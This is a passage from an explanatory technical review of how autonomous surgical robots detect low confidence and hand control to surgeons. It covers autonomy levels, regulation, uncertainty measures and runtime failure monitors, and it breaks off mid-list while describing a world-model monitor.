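# Handing control from autonomous surgical robots to human surgeons: detecting low confidence and the safety design of takeover

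## Surgical robots, their degrees of autonomy, and what a handover involves

A surgical robot has motorised arms that hold and move instruments during an operation. With most of these robots, a surgeon controls every movement. Some carry out part of an operation by themselves, such as milling a cavity in a bone, while a surgeon watches. Research groups want to extend this autonomy to soft tissue such as the bowel, blood vessels and gallbladder, which shifts, bleeds and differs from patient to patient. A robot operating on soft tissue will sometimes get into difficulty, and a surgeon will then have to take control from it, a transfer called a handover.

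### Teleoperation and supervised autonomy

In teleoperation the surgeon moves the robot's instruments through hand controls. The best-known example is the da Vinci, which Intuitive Surgical brought out in 2000 for laparoscopic surgery (operations through small cuts with a camera inside the body). *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017) describes the set-up. The surgeon sits at a console in a non-sterile part of the operating room, watching the camera picture and holding the controls. Arms beside the patient carry the camera and the instruments, whose tips bend like wrists. A computer calculates how fast each joint of the arm must turn for the tip to match the surgeon's hand movement, and it filters out tremor. Assistants stand at the table to hold tissue aside, work the suction and apply staples.

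Calculating joint speeds is a form of automation, but it doesn't affect where the instrument goes. In *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues call this arrangement "transparent teleoperation". They note that because the machine makes no decisions, Intuitive has been able to claim that the surgeon bears all legal responsibility unless something breaks. The newer da Vinci 5 can take instruments that let the surgeon feel pushing and pulling through the controls, but as Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, the surgeon still commands the camera and every instrument.

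In supervised autonomy, the robot carries out a task by itself while a surgeon watches and can intervene. Yip and Das give the example of ROBODOC, a bone-milling robot for knee replacement. Before the operation, the surgical team implants titanium pins in the patient's leg, and a CT scan records their position relative to the bone. Software plans the cutter's path, and the surgeon checks it. In the operating room, the robot lines up the plan with the pins and mills the cavity without manual help from the surgeon. In clinical trials, the robot left a surface that was smoother and closer to the plan than surgeons achieved by hand.

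Some machines fall between these two arrangements. With the Mako, another joint-replacement robot, the surgeon moves the cutter by hand, and the arm resists when the cutter reaches the edge of the planned volume. Engineers call this shared control. Yip and Das see little technical reason for the surgeon to hold the cutter, and attribute the design to how much of the procedure regulators were willing to leave to a computer.

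### The levels of autonomy

Researchers usually sort surgical robots by autonomy on a six-level scale. A 2017 editorial in *Science Robotics* introduced it, adapting the scale engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | Who does what | Surgical example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | The instruments copy the surgeon's hand movements | Removing a gallbladder with a da Vinci |
| 1: robot assistance | The surgeon moves the tool; the robot guides or restrains it | The Mako arm keeps the surgeon's cutter inside the planned part of the bone |
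| 2: task autonomy | The robot carries out one task to a set plan while the surgeon supervises | The AquaBeam robot's waterjet clears prostate tissue according to a treatment map |
| 3: conditional autonomy | The robot draws up or adjusts a plan for the individual patient and carries it out while the surgeon supervises | The TSolution One robot mills hip or knee bone to fit an implant |
| 4: high autonomy | The robot plans and performs a sequence of tasks, and replans when it has to | Imagined case: a robot removes a gallbladder and changes its plan on finding a second artery |
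| 5: full autonomy | The robot performs the whole operation with no surgeon involved | Imagined case: a robot takes out an appendix at a station with no surgeon |

Papers differ in how they number and name the levels of autonomy. Attanasio and colleagues put the da Vinci at Level 0, while *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) puts it at Level 1, the lowest level on its scale. Lee and colleagues place autonomous bone milling at Level 3 because the software produces a plan for the individual patient. *Surgery 4.0*, a review of operating-room technology, places the same kind of milling at Level 4. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* gives a version of the scale in which only Level 3 is called "supervised autonomy", although a surgeon also supervises at Levels 2 and 4.

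A different breakdown is more useful for describing handover. The same paper describes a 2017 technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, that splits a medical system's work into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. In teleoperation, the surgeon does all four. In supervised autonomy, the robot executes and perhaps also generates the options, while the surgeon does at least some of the monitoring. A handover returns execution to a surgeon who until then was only monitoring.

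Handover matters at the middle levels of autonomy, where the robot acts and a person is the fallback. At Levels 0 and 1 the surgeon is already moving the instruments, so there is nothing to hand over, and at Level 5 there is nobody to receive control. Safety at the middle levels depends on whether a surgeon who has not been operating can start at short notice, when the operation is going badly. This probably gets harder as the robot improves, because a surgeon who seldom has to step in has less practice at it.

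The Level 2 and 3 machines on the market instead limit risk by having the surgeon review the automated actions and decide which ones the robot should execute, according to Lee and colleagues. That works for a cutting path through bone, which a surgeon can inspect on a screen beforehand. Lee and colleagues doubt that it will be enough for more autonomous robots. Their doubt seems justified, because a robot that chooses its next movement from the latest camera image has no complete path for the surgeon to review in advance.

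### What is in clinical use in 2026

Most robotic surgery is teleoperation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 50 robotic systems for sale in the United States, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. In the best count by level of autonomy, which is slightly older, Lee and colleagues searched the agency's databases up to December 2023 and found 49 surgical robots. They put 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. The three at Level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles for transplants. Only 19 of the 49 had clinical test data, including all three at Level 3.

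Most new surgical robots have followed the same pattern. In July 2026 the FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's Ottava for general surgery, including appendix removals and gastric sleeves, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Johnson & Johnson’s robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization* (2026). It also has a console from which the surgeon works.

Camera arms are the mildest form of autonomy now in use. Maestro, from the French-American company Moon Surgical, has two arms that stand at the operating table and hold a laparoscope (the camera) and ordinary laparoscopic instruments. According to the company's FDA filing, reproduced by Innolitics, motors cancel the weight of the instrument, the surgeon moves it freely by the handle, and the arm keeps it in place when the surgeon lets go. A feature called ScoPilot recognises the instruments in the camera picture and moves the laparoscope to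 keep a chosen one in the centre. Moon Surgical (2025) announced FDA clearance for ScoPilot in March of that year. By then surgeons had used Maestro on more than 1,100 patients, according to the copy of the release on Surgical Robotics Technology, but that figure doesn't show how many of the operations involved ScoPilot.

If ScoPilot loses track of the instrument, the surgeon gets a bad view. That can be dangerous in the middle of a cut, but the surgeon controls the instruments and can stop at once. Taking over from a camera arm is therefore much less risky than taking over from a robot that is holding a blood vessel.

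Machines that do act on tissue by themselves perform narrow tasks planned in advance. Besides bone milling and the AquaBeam's waterjet, *Surgery 4.0* lists laser eye surgery. The surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, then the lasers cut the flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. In radiosurgery, the CyberKnife similarly aims beams of radiation at a tumour according to a plan that the surgeon has adjusted, using X-ray images and markers on a vest to follow the patient's breathing.

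Most of what happens in these tasks is predictable. Yip and Das say that, because bone is stiff, a plan made before the operation can be matched to the patient "without fail". Bone does change shape far less than bowel, but this claim seems too strong. They also warn that anatomy may keep shifting during an operation, and a perfectly planned cut will land in the wrong place if the leg slips.

Autonomy in soft-tissue surgery remains mostly in the laboratory. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously. About 70% were about guiding the camera, and the rest covered tasks such as pulling tissue taut, handling a needle or sucking away blood. About 62% of the evaluations used artificial models of anatomy, and the rest were split evenly between computer simulation and tissue outside the body.

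In September 2026 the FDA published 50 pages of draft guidance on what companies should submit for robotically assisted surgical devices, covering topics from control delay to training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). The draft excludes autonomous systems and those that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room, though the agency thinks some of its recommendations may be relevant to them (Medmarc, 2026, *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*). The FDA discussed both kinds of system at a public workshop on 2 and 3 December, which it had announced as a way to learn how to weigh their benefits and risks (FDA, 2026, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities*).

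### How a robot learns from surgeons, and where the learning runs out

Nobody can write out a cutting path for a gallbladder in advance, so researchers increasingly have the robot learn the task from surgeons. The robot learns a policy, which is a program that turns camera images and the robot's state (such as the positions of its joints) into movements. Engineers typically record surgeons doing the task by teleoperation, which pairs each camera image with the surgeon's next movement. They then train a neural network to produce something close to that movement when given the image. In use, the network receives a live image, produces a short stretch of movement, and repeats this with each new image until the task ends. Nordqvist describes one such system, SRT-H from Johns Hopkins University, which learned from videos of surgeons and in 2025 carried out a sequence of 17 tasks on gallbladders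 outside the body, including placing clips and cutting.

No set of recordings covers everything that can happen inside a patient, and training shapes the network's output only for images similar to those in the recordings. If an image shows a burst vessel or is blurred by a smeared lens, and no recording contained anything similar, the network will still produce a movement, but nothing in its training makes that movement sensible. Small errors can also compound. Skilled surgeons make few mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. If the gripper ends up three millimetres from where a surgeon would have put it, the next image is slightly unfamiliar, the next movement is likely to be slightly worse, and the robot can drift further from anything in its training. Engineers can record recoveries on purpose, and policies do cope with some novelty. For example, SRT-H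 handled deliberate changes to its starting position and to the look of the tissue.

Attanasio and colleagues distinguish automatic machines from autonomous ones. An automatic machine behaves predictably, makes small adjustments, and fails if conditions change too much. An autonomous one can make large adjustments by making a new plan. ROBODOC is automatic in this sense. A learned policy fits neither description well, since it adapts more than a milling machine does but may have no explicit plan or rules that a surgeon could check. When it fails, its movements may look as smooth as when it succeeds.

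### The stages of a handover

Suppose a robot is removing a gallbladder under supervision. It has to put clips on the artery that feeds the gallbladder and then cut between them. A handover would run roughly as follows.

1. Something goes wrong. A clip closes only part of the way across the artery, and blood starts to cover the view.
2. The robot detects it. This is the work of a monitor, a program that watches the run (one attempt at the task, from start to finish) and raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold.
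3. The robot warns the surgeon with a handover request, which might be a sound, a message on the screen or a vibration in the hand controls.
4. The robot holds. Until the surgeon has control, the instruments have to do something, and the name for that is the safe holding state. Letting go of everything would be a poor choice here if one of the instruments is pinching the artery.
5. The surgeon understands the situation: which clip failed, where the blood is coming from, what each instrument is gripping.
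6. Control passes. The hand controls now drive the instruments, and the policy no longer does.
7. The operation continues or reverses. The surgeon may add a clip and carry on by teleoperation, give the task back to the robot, or undo what the robot did. A surgeon can take off a badly placed clip. Nobody can uncut an artery.

The surgeon's part in this (noticing the request, understanding and acting) is the takeover. If the surgeon sees the trouble first and stops, pauses or corrects the robot without any request, that is an override, which depends on the surgeon's attention rather than on the monitor that triggers a requested handover. The order of the list is a simplification, because a well-designed robot would begin to hold when it warns the surgeon, or earlier.

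Detection, warning, understanding and transfer must together take less time than the fault needs to cause serious harm. A good holding state allows more time by preventing further harm from the robot itself, but the time is still limited because an injured artery keeps bleeding even when the instruments are still. Some actions are too fast for a handover. A surgeon who takes a second or two to react is too late to stop scissors that have started to close on the wrong duct.

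### The risks on the FDA official's list

That last case comes close to one of six risks of autonomy that Heather Agler, a deputy director of the FDA office responsible for surgical devices, listed in a talk on 4 August 2026, *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026). The risk is that a machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt or override it. Another is that the machine may fail to adapt to changing conditions, unusual anatomy or an unexpected state of the patient, which is the weakness of learned policies.

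Three of the others concern the clinician. Clinicians may defer to a system even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. They may lose track of the patient or the device because they have less to do, which makes them less able to step in. Or they may distrust the system and reject its actions, losing whatever benefit it offered. In the gallbladder case, a surgeon with automation bias sees the half-closed clip and assumes the robot is dealing with it, while one who has lost track does not see the clip at all. A louder alarm might help the second surgeon to look, but neither surgeon will learn from it what to do next, and it could cause distrust if it sounds too often.

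The remaining item, harm to the patient, includes uncontrolled bleeding and is the outcome of the others. Agler gave no figures for how often any of this happens, so the list shows what worries the regulator but not how large each danger is. The remedies she suggested were mostly testing, including user tests, animal studies and clinical studies. She also warned companies that adding autonomy can move a device from the moderate-risk class, where the FDA has put surgical robots so far, to the class that requires full premarket approval.

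## What it means for a robot to be outside its experience

Engineers use "low confidence" for at least four conditions in an autonomous robot. The camera image may be too noisy to determine what the robot should do. The policy may have had too little relevant training data. The image may be out of distribution, meaning unlike the policy's training data. The action under way may be failing. Each condition can occur without the others, and they call for different responses, so a single alarm is not enough, even though a burst vessel can cause all four at once.

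### Noise and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty is noise that no amount of training would remove, while epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data would remove. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) links the interest in separating the two partly to safety requirements.

Labels on surgical video are an example of noise. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which annotators outlined the duct and artery that a surgeon cuts when removing a gallbladder. The area they agreed on was only about 70% of the area that any of them marked. A network trained on such outlines will stay unsure where the duct ends, even if engineers collect many more. More data can reduce ignorance, however. A policy trained on three inflamed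 gallbladders may do badly on a fourth, and recordings of 300 more would probably help.

To tell noise from ignorance, engineers often train several copies of a network separately, which they call an ensemble, and compare the outputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the usual formula:

H(E[p]) = E[H(p)] + I

Here p is the set of probabilities that one copy assigns to the options, and E is the average over copies. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 bits when one option is certain and 1 bit when two options are equally likely. The left side is the total uncertainty. On the right, E[H(p)] is the average uncertainty within each copy (the noise), and I is the disagreement between copies (the ignorance).

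Suppose the robot must choose which of two ducts to clip. If every copy gives each duct 50%, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it noise. If half the copies give the left duct 100% and the other half give the right duct 100%, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is disagreement. If every copy gives the left duct 99%, the total is only about 0.08 bits, even if the left duct is the wrong one.

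The line between noise and ignorance depends on what the robot can sense. Video may never show whether a gripper holds a needle firmly, but a force sensor might. According to *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024), an added measurement can reduce noise by separating cases that used to overlap, but it increases ignorance because the same data now cover the possibilities more thinly. Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two categories are too few for all the ways people use them, and finds that "epistemic uncertainty" is used for several different mathematical quantities.

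### Unfamiliar views that do no harm

Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that "out of distribution" has no agreed definition. They distinguish a shift in the inputs, such as flying a drone at night after training it on daytime images, from the limits of a model's competence. A model may still perform well after a shift, and it may fail on a rare input without one because its training data happened to include too few examples.

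The gallbladder robot SRT-H still performed flawlessly when blood-like dyes changed the look of the tissue, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*. This shift was harmless, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every strange colour would have interrupted the robot unnecessarily. Dye is a mild test, though, because it changes the tissue's appearance without the danger of real bleeding.

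Unfamiliar inputs can also make a robot fail. In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025), a da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a research version of the da Vinci, pulled chicken muscle into target shapes. It succeeded in all 20 runs with good grasping points and simple goals, but in only 1 of 15 runs with a poor grasping point, a goal that needed several movements in sequence, or an unfamiliar tissue shape.

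The policy had learned entirely from a simulated box, which looks little like real meat, but the network receives only the tissue's three-dimensional outline, so colour and wetness can't mislead it. The robot needed help in 11 of 20 runs on chicken and in 10 of 20 when the researchers switched to bovine tissue. In a new task with two arms, one version of the monitor made seven handover requests in ten runs, only one of which was necessary.

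### Familiar views that hide a failure

A slipping needle shows the opposite problem. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, trained a policy to pick up a needle in simulation, then made the needle slide in the gripper. Any single frame may look normal, with a gripper, a needle and some tissue. The fault is visible across a sequence of frames, where the gripper moves and the needle doesn't follow.

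Huang and colleagues tested two scores, one based on disagreement between three copies of the policy and the other on how novel the image was. Both missed all 20 needle slips. A monitor that checked whether each new image fitted the earlier images and the commanded movement caught all 20, using a camera on the robot's wrist. The slips were artificial, and a real needle may slide less noticeably.

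They also froze the camera image on a real dVRK while it inserted a shunt (a small tube). The novelty and disagreement measures missed all ten of these failures too, unsurprisingly, since a repeated frame looks as familiar as it did the first time. The researchers suggest that a simple dedicated check may be enough to catch this kind of fault.

### The unusual bile duct

The hardest case is a policy that is confident and wrong, such as one that mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct during gallbladder removal. The gallbladder empties through the cystic duct into the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the bowel. To remove the gallbladder, a surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct. Cutting the common bile duct instead causes a serious injury.

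Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003), in *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, studied 252 bile duct injuries caused by human surgeons. In the most common type (61%), the surgeon mistook the common duct for the cystic duct and cut it deliberately. Tissue had stuck the neck of the gallbladder to the common duct and hidden the cystic duct, so the common duct seemed to run straight into the gallbladder. The illusion grew stronger as the surgeon cleaned the common duct, because it then moved with the gallbladder as a cystic duct would.

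Way and colleagues attribute 97% of the injuries to misperception and 3% to poor technique. The split depends partly on their criteria, because they counted any deliberate cut through a misidentified duct as misperception. Still, the videos they examined showed skilful dissection of the wrong structure.

For a robot the case is hypothetical, but it could arise if a policy learned from recordings in which the surgeon always clips the tube that runs into the base of the gallbladder. In the patient with the hidden cystic duct, the common duct fits that pattern. If all the copies in an ensemble learned from the same recordings, they may all choose the common duct, and their agreement will look like confidence.

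Li and colleagues found the same weakness in image classifiers. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its internal features to try to identify pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. This worked barely better than guessing, because the training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats. They also argue that disagreement between copies of a network becomes less useful as familiar data accumulate, because the copies have less room to differ, even on unfamiliar images. Although a robot's policy outputs movements rather than class labels, it also learns only the distinctions that its training rewards.

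A patient from an ordinary population can also be outside a robot's experience. *Factors Influencing Bile Duct Injuries* reports that 57% of people have the textbook branching of the bile ducts. In about 2%, a duct that drains part of the liver's right side joins the cystic duct, and a clip beyond the junction would block it. If a robot is trained on recordings of 100 randomly chosen patients, there is a 13% chance (0.98 to the power of 100) that none of them has this variant.

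### Kinds of failure

Whether a monitor can detect a failure depends partly on how the robot behaves as it fails. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) divides failures into erratic failures and failures to make progress. In an erratic failure, each new planned movement contradicts the last, as when a robot wavers between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. In a failure to make progress, the plans are consistent but don't accomplish the task. The robot may stall, drift off, or put an object in the wrong place.

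Agia and colleagues treat erratic failures as urgent and say the others need no immediate intervention. That is reasonable for the general manipulation tasks they studied but not for surgery, where a smooth, consistent cut through the wrong duct would count as a failure to make progress and therefore as not urgent. A monitor may also detect this kind of failure very late. In a box-closing test described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a model that judged progress from video simply declared failure once the time limit had passed.

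Surgical researchers use another division, between steps done badly and wrong steps. Hutchinson, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Executional and Procedural Errors in Dry-lab Robotic Surgery Experiments*, define an executional error as the failure of a specific movement task, such as dropping a needle. A procedural error is the omission or rearrangement of steps that the surgeon otherwise performs correctly. The two divisions cut across each other, as these invented examples show:

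| | Executional error | Procedural error |
|---|---|---|
| Erratic | The gripper darts between two places to grasp the needle | The robot keeps switching between clipping and further dissection |
| No progress | The robot pushes a badly angled needle steadily, and the tip never comes out | The robot cuts the duct smoothly before placing the second clip |

Many executional errors do little damage. Hutchinson and colleagues reviewed recordings of eight surgeons practising on the da Vinci with artificial materials, and found at least one executional error in 46% of the suturing movements. Most involved repeated attempts or an instrument out of view, and the surgeons dropped the needle only three times in 750 movements. A robot that made errors at this rate and requested a handover at each one would do so in nearly half of its movements. Procedural deviations are also poor evidence of danger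 by themselves, because some reflect a surgeon's style.

Cutting the wrong duct is better seen as a procedural error, in which the surgeon or robot has skipped a check, because it can happen without any executional error. Before cutting anything, surgeons are supposed to reach the "critical view of safety", which Cosma and colleagues describe as clearing the area around the cystic duct, freeing the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and confirming that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. Severe inflammation can make reaching this view unsafe or impossible. Instrument movements alone may not show whether the check took place.

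### The argument for handing over when unsure

Even if a robot should hand over control when it is unsure, and can measure when it is unsure, it does not follow that it can hand over in time. The argument for relying on handover depends on all of the following assumptions.

1. An unsure robot should hand over. The dyed gallbladder counts against this if "unsure" means that the view is unfamiliar, because the robot could carry on safely. Noise counts against it too. If a smeared lens hides the duct, the surgeon can't see it either, and the remedy is to clean the lens.
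2. The robot can measure when it is unsure. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) sets out the usual assumption, that ensemble copies agree on familiar situations and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The unusual bile duct defeats this when all the copies share the same mistake. Thompson and colleagues found that the raw amount of disagreement hardly separated successful runs from failed ones, although its change at the start of a run was much more informative.
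3. A robot that is about to cause harm is unsure. Nobody states this premise, but without it a perfect measure of uncertainty would still miss dangerous cases. The slipping needle defeats it, and so does the frozen camera. The policy's output can be entirely normal for the image it receives while the operation goes wrong.
4. There is enough time between the alarm and the harm. Scissors already closing on a duct defeat this.
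5. The surgeon will do better. The bile duct counts against this as well. In 75% of the cases that Way and colleagues studied, the surgeon finished the operation without suspecting an injury, and surgeons recognised only 15 of the 252 early enough to limit the damage.

Measured uncertainty therefore can't guarantee that every failure will be caught, but it can catch some early enough to be useful. In Thompson and colleagues' 40 runs on chicken and bovine tissue, the robot alone would have succeeded 47.5% of the time, and handover requests raised that to 95%.

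### When a robot should request a handover

A better criterion is whether the robot performs worse. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) call a new set of environments out of distribution only if the policy's average cost there is higher than in training. The cost might be 0 for a successful grasp and 1 for a failed one. By this standard, a change of colour doesn't put the environments out of distribution if it doesn't affect the robot's performance.

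This method handles the dyed gallbladder, but it can't guide decisions during an operation. It needs the costs of completed runs, and a surgeon can't wait for several operations to finish before learning whether the current one is going wrong. It also compares the robot with its own past performance, so a policy that was equally dangerous in training would pass.

For a single operation, the definition should be that a robot ought to request a handover when, on the available evidence, carrying on has a higher expected harm than handing over. Expected harm is the sum of each bad outcome's probability multiplied by its severity. Handing over can also cause harm, through delay, the surgeon's mistakes and, as Thompson and colleagues note, distraction from another patient.

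The probabilities can't come from the policy's confidence alone, because in the bile duct case that confidence is high but misplaced. They must also reflect how often similar-looking operations have gone wrong. For human surgeons, Cosma and colleagues put the rate of major bile duct injury at roughly 0.15% to 0.36% of gallbladder removals.

Suppose a robot about to cut a duct has a 1 in 500 chance of having the wrong one, and that cutting the wrong one would do 1,000 units of harm (all figures here are invented). The expected harm of carrying on is 2 units, even though the robot is 99.8% likely to be right. If the delay from calling the surgeon does half a unit of harm, the call is worthwhile only if the surgeon would catch more than a quarter of the wrong ducts. Now suppose the robot has a 10% chance of missing a grasp on dyed tissue, and a miss does 1 unit of harm because the robot has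 to try again. The expected harm is 0.1 units, less than the harm from the delay, so the robot should carry on even though it is much less likely to succeed than in the first case.

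## How a robot can detect that it is failing or unsure

A robot can't measure expected harm directly, so a monitor has to calculate a score from camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a record of the movements it has commanded. The score should stay low while the operation goes well and rise when it doesn't. Engineers have five main ways of calculating it, but with each method, some failures barely change the score.

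### Classifiers trained on labelled errors

The most direct method is to train a neural network on examples of errors. People watch recordings of operations and mark where each error begins and ends, and the network learns to tell the marked stretches from the rest. During an operation, the network receives data from the previous few seconds and outputs the probability that they contain an error.

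Roodabeh, Li and Alemzadeh (2026), in *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, built a classifier of this kind to detect errors surgeons make while suturing. It analyses two seconds of video at a time, along with each instrument's position, speed and opening angle if they were recorded. Adding short written descriptions of what the surgeon might be doing and how it might go wrong improved the results. The whole calculation takes about 36 milliseconds, which is fast enough for live video.

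Accuracy is a bigger problem than speed. The classifier correctly classified about 72% of windows in recordings of practice suturing and about 62% in recordings of real prostate operations. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of errors found, were 0.76 and 0.75 out of 1, respectively. In one operation, it detected a needle slipping in the tissue in a bloody, cluttered view, but it missed the first error in the same video because its estimated probability of an error rose too little.

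Judging each window separately also lets false alarms accumulate. Suppose a monitor judges a new window every 1.2 seconds, as this classifier does, and wrongly flags 5% of them. If errors were independent, the chance of a minute (50 windows) without a false alarm would be 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. The real chance is probably higher because errors tend to cluster, but a per-window error rate can still make a monitor look much more reliable than it would seem to a surgeon.

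A robot may fail in ways that no surgeon does. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor trained on a robot's own failures. The robot pushes and turns a guidewire and catheter through the veins of the brain, towards the site for an implant. It learned its policy in simulation, where failures are harmless. The researchers labelled the last 20 control steps before each failure (a little under three seconds) as dangerous and everything else as safe, so the monitor learned to estimate the probability of failure within the next 20 steps. It raised an alarm when that probability reached 50%.

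In simulation, the alarm went off before 205 of 206 failures, typically about three seconds ahead, and in only 16 of 794 successful runs. These figures may overstate how well the monitor detects trouble, because one of its inputs was how far the run had progressed, and simulated runs seem to have counted as failures when time ran out. The warnings could therefore have depended partly on elapsed time.

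The monitor did worse in 20 runs through 3D-printed models of the veins. The estimated risk rose before failures, but on the longer of the two routes it also averaged more than 50% through much of the later part of the successful runs, so the monitor would often have raised false alarms. Robertshaw and colleagues suggest that the device's motion, its timing or the coordinates taken from the X-ray images differed from those in the simulation.

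Labels are also scarcest for some of the errors that matter most. *CARES* (Low, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) marked 915 errors in video of suturing from 20 robotic prostate operations. Only 14 were tissue-handling errors, the category that covers damage from excessive force. A classifier can't learn much from 14 examples, and it has no examples of complications that nobody has recorded.

### Disagreement between copies of the policy

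The remaining methods need no labelled failures for training, although some researchers use failed runs to set the threshold. One is to train an ensemble and measure how much its copies disagree. The entropy formula works when a robot chooses between a few options, such as two ducts. For a continuous movement, engineers usually measure the variance of the copies' proposals:

Var(p̂) = (1/N) Σ ‖p̂ᵢ − p̂‖²

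Here N is the number of copies, p̂ᵢ is the movement copy i proposes, and p̂ is the average of the proposals. Suppose five copies propose moving the gripper 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 mm to the right. The average is 10 mm and the variance is 0.4 mm². If they propose 2, 5, 10, 15 and 18 mm, the average is still 10 mm, but the variance is 35.6 mm².

Thompson and colleagues used five neural networks to control a robot that pulled chicken and bovine tissue into shape. All five learned from the same 11,566 simulated examples but started from different random weights. At each step, every network proposed a movement, and the robot made the average one. To measure how much the proposals differed, the researchers calculated one variance for the change in the gripper's position and a similar figure for its rotation.

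Since the raw variance hardly separated good runs from bad ones, they used its change from one step to the next:

u(t) = Var(p̂ₜ) − Var(p̂ₜ₋₁)

In successful runs, the copies usually came much closer to agreement after the robot's first movement, but less so in failed runs. The monitor therefore requests a handover if the variance hasn't fallen by a set amount after that movement. The change in variance distinguished successful runs from failed ones far better than the raw variance did. For position, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two groups, a measure of how different two distributions are, was 3.11 for the change in variance and 0.36 for the raw variance.

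The score may partly measure progress. As the tissue nears its target shape, the remaining movements get smaller, which leaves less room for the copies' proposals to differ. If the first pull achieves little, the proposals stay large, and the differences between them may too. That would make the score useful for this task but harder to apply to tasks where the movements don't shrink as the robot nears its goal.

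The researchers set the thresholds on 30 runs with chicken and tested them on 40 new runs, half of them with bovine tissue:

| Score | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 19 of 21 | 4 of 19 |
| Rotation | 19 of 21 | 8 of 19 |
| Either one | 20 of 21 | 9 of 19 |

Adding the rotation score to the position score caught one more failure but caused five more false alarms. In the two-arm task, the rotation score instead did better than the position score, which triggered too many requests. The rotation score triggered only one request in ten runs, during the one run that needed it.

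An early request is valuable because it comes before the robot has pulled hard on anything. But a threshold that applies only to the first step gives little protection against trouble that starts later, such as a grip that fails halfway through. The method also needs several networks. An alternative called Monte Carlo dropout needs only one, and switches off random parts of it to produce varied proposals. When Thompson and colleagues tried it, the robot failed all ten runs of a task that the ensemble performed perfectly.

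Disagreement can also be slow to appear. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* describes a simulated test in which the needle dropped at step 8 and the ensemble's disagreement passed the threshold only at step 30. The paper suggests that the gripper and the artificial tissue mostly hid the needle, so the image changed little. Because the result takes the highest score across 12 runs at each step, the alarm in a typical run may have come even later.

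The same paper describes a problem with variance as a measure. A task often has several good solutions, and copies that choose different ones will disagree even though none is wrong. If half the proposals go 10 mm left of an obstacle and half go 10 mm right, the variance is 100 mm². If they are scattered evenly across those 20 mm, including straight into the obstacle, the variance is only about 33 mm².

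Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use entropy to avoid this. They sort many proposed actions from a single policy into bins and measure how widely the actions spread across them. With 16 bins, two equal groups that each fall in a single bin have an entropy of 1 bit. An even scatter across all the bins is more worrying, and it gets a higher score of 4 bits.

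### Scores for unusual images

A monitor can ignore the policy's proposals and ask only whether the camera image resembles those from successful runs. Römer and colleagues do this with two networks. One, g, has random weights that never change. The other, f, learns to reproduce g's output on images o from successful runs. The score is the distance between their outputs:

s = ‖f(o) − g(o)‖

Random network distillation detects unfamiliar images by comparing the outputs of two neural networks. The first has fixed, random weights, and the second is trained to imitate it on familiar images only. Their outputs tend to differ on an unfamiliar image, and the size of the difference is used as a score. Römer and colleagues apply the method to the control policy's internal summary of the image instead of the raw pixels, which should make the score less sensitive to changes that don't affect the robot's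 movements. They also add up the scores over a short period, because policies can often cope with a brief oddity.

Another image score, logpZO, uses a network that converts image summaries into random-looking numbers clustered around zero. Familiar images end up near zero and unusual ones further out.

Both scores tend to rise for harmless novelty, such as the dyed gallbladder. Römer and colleagues therefore raise an alarm only when the images are unusual and the policy's proposals also have high entropy. This should reduce false alarms, but it misses a case that a surgical monitor has to catch, in which the policy makes confident proposals from an image too unusual to be relied on.

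### Models that predict the next view

A world model is a network that predicts what a robot will observe after a given movement. The monitor that caught the slipping needles uses one. Huang and colleagues call this monitor FoMo-FD, and it works in four steps:

1. Two networks compress each camera image to 2,048 numbers.
2. The world model receives four successive compressed images and the four movements that the policy commands next.
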